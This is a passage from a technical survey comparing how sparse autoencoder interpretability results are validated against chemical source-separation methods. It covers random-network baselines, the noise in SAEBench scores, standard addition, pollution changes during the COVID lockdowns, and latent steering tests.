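Researchers can also randomise the network instead of the SAE. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also applying every interpretability method to a network with random weights, and treating the result as the null hypothesis in a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for testing many regions at once.

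Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the original models, on the same models before training, and on versions with randomised weights. One randomised version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. To score a latent's label, they showed a language model the label and text with certain tokens marked, and asked whether the marked tokens matched the label.

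For the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped. The gap was larger for small models. Heap and colleagues note that earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess models also found clearer differences. In a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and labelling scores fell to near chance even though the network's other weights were trained.

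The control points to a likely explanation. A random network still receives the same vector each time it reads the same word. If the input is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, a random matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions change but the sparse code $z$ stays the same. An SAE can therefore find easily described latents for individual words even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues present this as one possible cause, since their small experiments suggest that random networks may also make their inputs sparser.

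Some of the labels were still poor. In one randomised network, a latent's strongest examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", so it was evidently responding to the token "Stark". The labelling model labelled it as a detector of people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only that label would think the network had learned an abstract concept.

A different measure did separate the networks. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

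$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, the average entropy rose in later layers, whereas in randomised networks it tended to stay low. Trained networks also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim that average labelling scores can't show that SAEs learn something from training, but they explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from it. High entropy alone isn't enough evidence of learning either, because the control with inconsistent token vectors had high entropy and bad labels.

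Some of the overlap may come from the labelling method. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers thought the results were valid but partly due to the labelling pipeline. This second-hand report fits with *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which varied the text collection, the sample of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. According to its subtitle, such choices account for most of the variance in labelling scores.

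Later studies found that other scores can also fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), SAEs explained about the same share of variance in trained and untrained Pythia-70M. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained high labelling scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2, although the latents didn't recur across seeds. Measuring recurrence might therefore help identify a random network when labelling scores don't, but recurrence also has to be compared with the level expected by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with little training, the similarity between decoders can stay within 1.5 percent of that between random dictionaries even when reconstruction already appears to have converged.

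Klotz and colleagues kept the trained network but tested an untrained SAE on it. Their own matching scores dropped sharply, as they should. But CKNNA, which measures whether items have the same neighbours in two representations, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. A researcher who used CKNNA to choose between dictionaries could therefore pick an untrained one.

### An audit of the standard benchmark

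SAEBench is the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin audited six of its tests by running them repeatedly on the same SAE, following them through training and comparing them with the truth on synthetic data. Besides the tests described above, the six include a larger probing suite, sae-probes, with 113 datasets instead of 5, and two tests that remove latents:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a set in which all doctors are men. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
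- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether recognition of that class suffers more than recognition of the others.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed of the test. Suppose that two SAEs are equally good and each gets one run. If the standard deviation between runs is $s$, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Since $s$ comes from only five runs, a 95 percent test uses Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose critical value is 2.776. The smallest reliable difference is then

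$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated labelling | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

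On sae-probes, an SAE that scored 0.810 would be reliably better than one that scored 0.800, but an SAE that scored 0.805 would not. On SCR, even a score of 0.43 would not be reliably better than 0.351. On TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

Averaging several runs per SAE makes smaller differences reliable. Under Chanin's formula, the factor of 3.93 falls to about 2.3 with three runs and 1.5 with five. The values printed in the paper, 1.6 and 1.0, are too low. For SCR, five runs per SAE would reduce the smallest reliable difference from 0.086 to about 0.03.

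The probing gap between the trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder baseline was 0.029, less than the 0.035 that a single run of the test could reliably detect. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, but their scores varied more between seeds than Chanin's did between runs, and the gap wasn't significant. Their labelling scores came from one run with 200 latents per SAE. In Chanin's runs with 200 latents, the standard deviation was about 0.01, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be noise. The baselines may therefore appear to match the trained SAEs partly because the tests are too noisy to tell them apart.

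### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin then trained four quite different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. Reconstruction, probing, labelling and the main editing score improved. But TPP fell in all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even at its usual setting of 10 latents. A researcher using TPP or SCR could conclude that training had made the dictionary worse.

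Similar SAEs were harder to tell apart, which matters because most proposed improvements to SAEs are small changes. Chanin compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each trained from three seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between versions that clearly exceeded the noise from seeds and checkpoints, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several tests, including single-latent sparse probing, a different version scored best for each seed. The average rank correlation between scores was a moderate 0.44 for the four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 for the similar ones.

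A steady score that improves with training can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, whose features are known, and correlated each test's score with the matched cosine score. Chanin couldn't include the labelling and editing tests because they require real text and a real language model.

| Test | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with the matched cosine score |
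|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. Even with the usual 10 removed, a perfect dictionary, built from the true directions and exact activations, had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP.

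Sparse probing did better, but its scores saturated too early to distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their matched cosine scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. High probing accuracy therefore does not guarantee accurate directions, as the Frozen Decoder also showed. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six tests, although it also has problems with variants of one design.

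### Passing a random baseline

Some SAE results do hold up when compared with random dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity, and kept the extra weight on rare latents. The researchers had decided in advance to describe their result as an effect of the weighting if the random version came within noise of the trained SAE on at least half of 16 tasks. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random version did worse than the model's ordinary activations on every task in the main comparison.

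A dictionary can contain real information and beat a random baseline but still work less well than a simpler method. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested directions from 15 dictionaries by using them to edit a model of astronomical images. All 15 beat a random direction of the same length, but 13 did worse than a direction obtained by subtracting one average activation from another. Changing only the training seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points.

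*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls the comparison with a fully random network a weak test and suggests more specific ones. A researcher could randomise a single block to see whether a result depends on what that block learned, or use partly trained checkpoints to see when the result first appears.

### What unmixing could borrow

Zhao and colleagues' list of the usual checks on real images doesn't include a comparison with random components. HFC's noise test and the all-zero baseline for abundance error are related, but neither measures how well arbitrary endmembers would reconstruct a scene. An analyst needs to know that before treating a low reconstruction error as evidence.

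Completely random spectra would be too easy to beat, because a few jagged curves can't reproduce smooth reflectance. Korznikov and colleagues had a similar problem and drew some of their random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, which raised the Frozen Decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57. For a hyperspectral image, an analyst could pick random pixels and use them as endmembers. In the worked example with three samples, one of the three possible pairs reconstructs the data perfectly with non-negative amounts, although both of its endmembers are 13 degrees from the true ones. Zero error is therefore little evidence that a method has found the true endmembers, because a random pair can also achieve it.

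The random network has a possible equivalent in pollution data. An analyst could shuffle the measurements of each chemical species separately across days, which keeps every concentration but breaks the tendency of species from one source to rise and fall together. Any profile that PMF still finds repeatedly must then come from the typical concentrations or the method's constraints. Both proposals adapt the SAE baselines, and both would test the score or the method without anyone needing to know what the scene or the air contained.

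## Changing one component and watching the result

Random baselines show whether a score can distinguish a trained dictionary from an arbitrary one, but not whether a particular component corresponds to a real substance or concept. A chemist can test that by deliberately changing the sample, and an interpretability researcher can do much the same with a network.

### Standard addition

Suppose an analyst suspects that one PARAFAC component in a water sample is a certain dye. In standard addition, the analyst adds known amounts of the dye to portions of the sample and measures them again. If the suspicion is right, the component's score $s$ should follow

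$$s = k\,(c_0 + \Delta)$$

where $c_0$ is the original concentration, $\Delta$ is the added concentration and $k$ is the signal per unit. If the score is 12 in the original sample, 20 after an addition of 2 milligrams per litre and 28 after an addition of 4, each milligram contributes 4. The original sample therefore contained 3 milligrams per litre. Murphy and colleagues point out that an analyst can't convert scores to concentrations while the substance remains unidentified.

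The other components should not change, and this half of the test can expose errors that a perfect fit hides. In the worked example with two sources, the second sample contains one unit of each and reads (5, 4, 5). Adding one unit of the first source, whose profile is (4, 2, 1), gives (9, 6, 6). The correct solution and both extreme rotations of the first profile reproduce both readings exactly, but they assign different amounts to the second source:

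| Solution | Amounts before | Amounts after |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, $t = 0$ | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| $t = 1/4$ | 1 and 1.25 | 2 and 1.50 |
| $t = -1/3$ | 1 and 0.67 | 2 and 0.33 |

Nobody added any of the second source, so a change in its amount means that the first profile is wrong.

A component can pass this test even when another component's profile is wrong. Suppose the first profile is correct, but the second is (0, 1.5, 3.75) instead of (1, 2, 4). Adding one unit of the first source then changes the estimated amounts from 1.25 and 1 to 2.25 and 1. Only the first component rises, and by exactly one unit, but its amount is 0.25 too high both times. The analyst would discover this only by adding more of the second source too.

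### Riboflavin and lime flowers

Privitera and Lozano (2017), in *Development of a second-order standard addition fluorescence method*, measured riboflavin (vitamin B2) in urine. The same amount of riboflavin produced about 12 percent less signal in urine than in water, so a calibration in water would have underestimated the concentration. Other substances in urine glow at the same wavelengths, so they combined standard addition with PARAFAC. In one volunteer's urine they found 0.90 milligrams per litre. After adding 2.0 milligrams per litre, they found 2.9. Across 24 volunteers, PARAFAC recovered between 89 and 112 percent of the added vitamin.

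They also needed urine without riboflavin, so they left a pooled sample under a lamp for 120 hours to destroy the vitamin. Removing one ingredient without affecting the others can be harder than adding it, and here the light also changed the rest of the urine's fluorescence, perhaps by breaking down other compounds or forming new ones.

In another test, the samples also contained the antibiotic ofloxacin. PARAFAC still needed only two components, one for riboflavin and one that apparently combined the antibiotic with the urine. The riboflavin estimates remained usable, although their typical error rose from 4.8 to 11.2 percent. Successful additions of riboflavin therefore supported only the riboflavin component.

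A correct component can also fail to respond when its substance is added. Rubio, Ortiz and Sarabia (2014), in *Identification and quantification of carbamate pesticides in dried lime tree flowers*, made ten additions of two pesticides and a breakdown product to an extract of lime flowers. The fluorescence didn't change, and PARAFAC gave all three substances scores of zero. The components were correct, since their spectra closely matched those of the pure substances, but compounds in the extract were suppressing the fluorescence (quenching). When Rubio and colleagues diluted the extract tenfold and repeated the test, each addition changed the signal. They concluded that a fivefold dilution was enough for measuring all three.

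### When a source stops

Air researchers can't add a measured dose of diesel exhaust to a city, but sometimes a source stops or weakens on its own. Heavy snow can halt highway traffic for a day, and the 2020 pandemic lockdowns reduced it for weeks. If a PMF factor represents traffic, its contribution should fall at those times.

In *PM10 variation, composition, and source analysis in Tuscany (Italy)*, Giardi, Nava and colleagues compared particles from three sites before and during the Italian lockdown. In *Impact of the COVID-19 lockdown to a port-city area*, Tobarra, Yubero and colleagues (2024) compared 2020 with an earlier year at the edge of the port of Alicante, Spain.

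| Factor | What happened to the source | Change in the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Tuscany, traffic | Travel fell by 76% | −77%, −99% and −80% |
| Tuscany, sea salt | The wind changed direction | −88%, −98% and −93% |
| Alicante, ships, lockdown | Cruise ships stopped coming | −84% |
| Alicante, traffic, lockdown | Far fewer cars | −39% |
| Alicante, traffic, whole year | 28% fewer cars | None |
| Alicante, bulk cargo | Loading continued | Not significant |

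The traffic factors fell during the lockdown, as expected, and the bulk cargo factor didn't fall significantly while the port kept loading limestone and gypsum. But in Tuscany the sea-salt factor fell even more than the traffic factor. The air there had come mainly from the sea before the lockdown, but came from the opposite direction during it. An analyst who looked only for factors that fell in March 2020 could have mistaken sea salt for exhaust.

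Giardi and colleagues therefore checked the same weeks in 2006 and 2013, using data from two of the sites. The traffic factor barely changed between the two periods in those years, so the season alone doesn't explain the fall in 2020. Weather may have had the opposite effect in Alicante, where Tobarra and colleagues suggest that more days of stagnant air offset the smaller number of cars over the year as a whole.

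Both groups fitted PMF to ordinary and lockdown days together. This helps separate traffic from other sources, but the lockdown days also shaped the factor they were supposed to test. A stricter test would be to fit the profiles to ordinary days only, keep them fixed, and estimate the contributions during the lockdown.

Researchers can't run either kind of test on a scene that has already been photographed from the air. Nobody can add alunite to the hillsides of Cuprite as they were in 1997. The DLR researchers could lay fabric on a lawn only because they planned their own flight. Adding a library spectrum to the pixels on a computer would test a method against its own mixing equation, which is the same-model trap again. A network is much easier to experiment on, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice with one change and keep the weights and the rest of the text the same.

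### Changing the input

The closest equivalent of standard addition is to add a concept to the input and measure the latent's activation. For example, a latent that supposedly represents snow should be active on "The road was closed because of snow" and inactive when the cause is changed to an accident. It should stay active when "road" is changed to "bridge". If it doesn't also respond to a sentence about white flakes settling on the tarmac, it may be detecting the word instead of the concept. Klotz and colleagues ran this kind of test on images, using edited bird photographs.

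A language model can write many such texts. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, includes one prompt for a plain answer to an instruction and another for an answer with elements of a given concept. The second prompt also instructs the model to avoid words from the concept's definition where possible, which makes it harder for a latent to succeed by detecting a single word.

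This test differs from standard addition in two ways. First, the amount added is unknown, because there is no unit for measuring how much snow a sentence contains. A researcher could compare a dusting with a blizzard, but the network may not represent the difference as a stronger activation in one direction. Second, the addition is impure, since a sentence about snow is usually also about winter and cold. Varying the surrounding text helps separate these topics, just as lockdowns in every season would help pollution studies separate the effect of a lockdown from the effect of the season.

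Something like quenching can also occur in a TopK SAE. With $k = 20$, the SAE sets a latent to zero whenever 20 others have larger values, even if the concept is present. Putting the concept in a shorter, simpler text would be the equivalent of dilution. If the latent then becomes active, competition from other latents had kept it at zero in the original text.

### Changing the latent

The other neural test leaves the input alone and changes the latent's value from $z_i$ to $z_i'$. With $d_i$ for the latent's decoder direction, the new activation is

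$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

Setting $z_i'$ to zero removes the latent's contribution, and setting it above its original value amplifies that contribution. The rest of the activation stays the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. The network then finishes its computation from $x'$, and the researcher compares the output with the original. Without the snow latent, for example, the model might no longer predict that the road needs ploughing.

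Here a researcher knows the size of each change, and can set the latent to zero, half its original value and twice its original value to check whether the output changes steadily. Very large values are risky because they produce activations that never occur on real text. Fluorescence has a similar limit. Murphy and colleagues note that adding more of a substance to a sample that already absorbs a lot of light can reduce that substance's signal.

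Changing the input tests an SAE's encoder, and changing the latent tests its decoder. Chanin's SAE with shuffled decoder directions would have passed the encoder test and failed the decoder test. Standard addition doesn't need two tests, because the added substance produces the spectrum that the instrument records.

### Intended effects and side effects in RAVEL

An edit that changes the right answer may also change many others, so RAVEL, the test that copies latent values from Tokyo to Paris, scores the two effects separately. The cause score is the share of edits that change the target attribute, so that the model puts Paris in Japan. The isolation score is the share of answers about other attributes, such as the language, that stay the same. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. Replacing the whole activation would change every attribute and score 0.5, the same as changing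 nothing, so only a higher score shows that the latents separate one attribute from the rest. On a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, Chanin measured an average cause score of 0.676 and an average disentanglement score of 0.706, which implies an isolation score of about 0.74. Roughly a third of the edits therefore failed to change the target, and about a quarter of the other answers changed.

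Some side effects of an edit may be correct. If the network infers a city's language from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language. The isolation score would then count a faithful edit as a failure. RAVEL also edits a set of latents at once, so a good score doesn't show that each latent represents the attribute.

### SAE steering against simpler methods

Steering means changing a model's activations to make its output show some concept. AxBench compares ways of doing this on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rates each output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it shows the concept, whether it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output that shows the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero.

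Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, such as the difference between two average activations, and weren't competitive at detecting concepts either. The editing experiment on the astronomical model had a similar outcome.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It uses AxBench's ratings on two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it, a version trained to follow instructions, with labels from several Stack Exchange forums. This is compatible with AxBench's finding if the result depends on how a researcher finds the latent for a concept. AxBench takes its concepts from machine-written descriptions of latents, which are often inaccurate. A latent with a wrong description would fail to steer towards the described concept even if it represented another concept perfectly.

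These comparisons measure how useful a latent is for controlling the network. They are weaker evidence about whether the latent is one of the network's own units. A prompt can steer well because it activates many features at once, so a latent can steer less well than a prompt and still match one of those units.

### Why an effect doesn't identify a direction

Winning a steering comparison isn't proof either. For a small edit of size $\delta$ along a direction $d$ of length one, the change in an output $y$ is approximately

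$$\Delta y \approx \delta\,(g \cdot d) = \delta\,\lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which $y$ rises fastest, and $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $d$. Suppose the network computes $y$ from a single feature $f$, so that $g$ points along $f$. A latent at 60 degrees to $f$ has a cosine of 0.5 and still produces half the effect. Doubling the strength of the edit makes up the difference. Even a typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.02 and would, by this formula, have the same effect at about 50 times the strength, though so large an edit would probably disrupt the network in other ways. If researchers tune the strength separately for each direction, an inaccurate direction can look as good as the true one. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's high editing score is consistent with this.

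A blend can even affect the output more than a pure feature does. Suppose an output depends equally on two perpendicular features, $f_1$ for snow and $f_2$ for cold. The direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so its effect on the output is 0.71 + 0.71, or about 1.41, times that of either feature alone at the same strength. Choosing the direction with the strongest effect would therefore select the blend. This may partly explain why differences of averages steer well, since they also include features that tend to occur with the concept.

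Measuring several outputs narrows the possibilities, because each output has a different gradient along which to test the direction. If one output depends only on snow and another only on cold, the blend changes both, while a pure snow latent changes only the first. The measurements would still miss any part of $d$ that none of the measured outputs depend on.

### Results that count against a latent

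No single failed test is conclusive, as in the lime flower example. The table lists results that should lower a researcher's confidence in a latent, along with alternative explanations to check. It is inferred from the chemical and neural tests together.

| Result | Probable fault | Alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The latent stays at zero when the concept appears | It doesn't detect the concept | Competition from stronger latents, or absorption by a more specific one |
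| It also responds when the concept is absent | It detects a word or a related concept | Accidental differences between the texts |
| Removing it changes nothing | The network doesn't use the direction | Other latents that carry the same information |
| Unrelated answers change as much as related ones | The direction is a blend | The network derives one answer from the other |
| A random direction of equal strength does as much | The effect is a general disturbance | An edit far outside the latent's normal range |

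The third alternative is serious because Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Removing one relevant unit may well have no visible effect. A researcher can check for this by removing groups of latents that fire on the same concept.

To test for a suspected blend, the researcher can subtract the suspected part from the direction and repeat the edit. Suppose a snow latent has the direction $0.8 f_2 + 0.6 f_1$, and the researcher has already labelled $f_2$ as cold. Removing the part along $f_2$ leaves $0.6 f_1$, which the researcher rescales to length one. If the new direction makes the model write about snow but not cold, the latent contained a snow feature but pointed mostly toward cold. If the effect on snow disappears, the latent's cold component was producing it.
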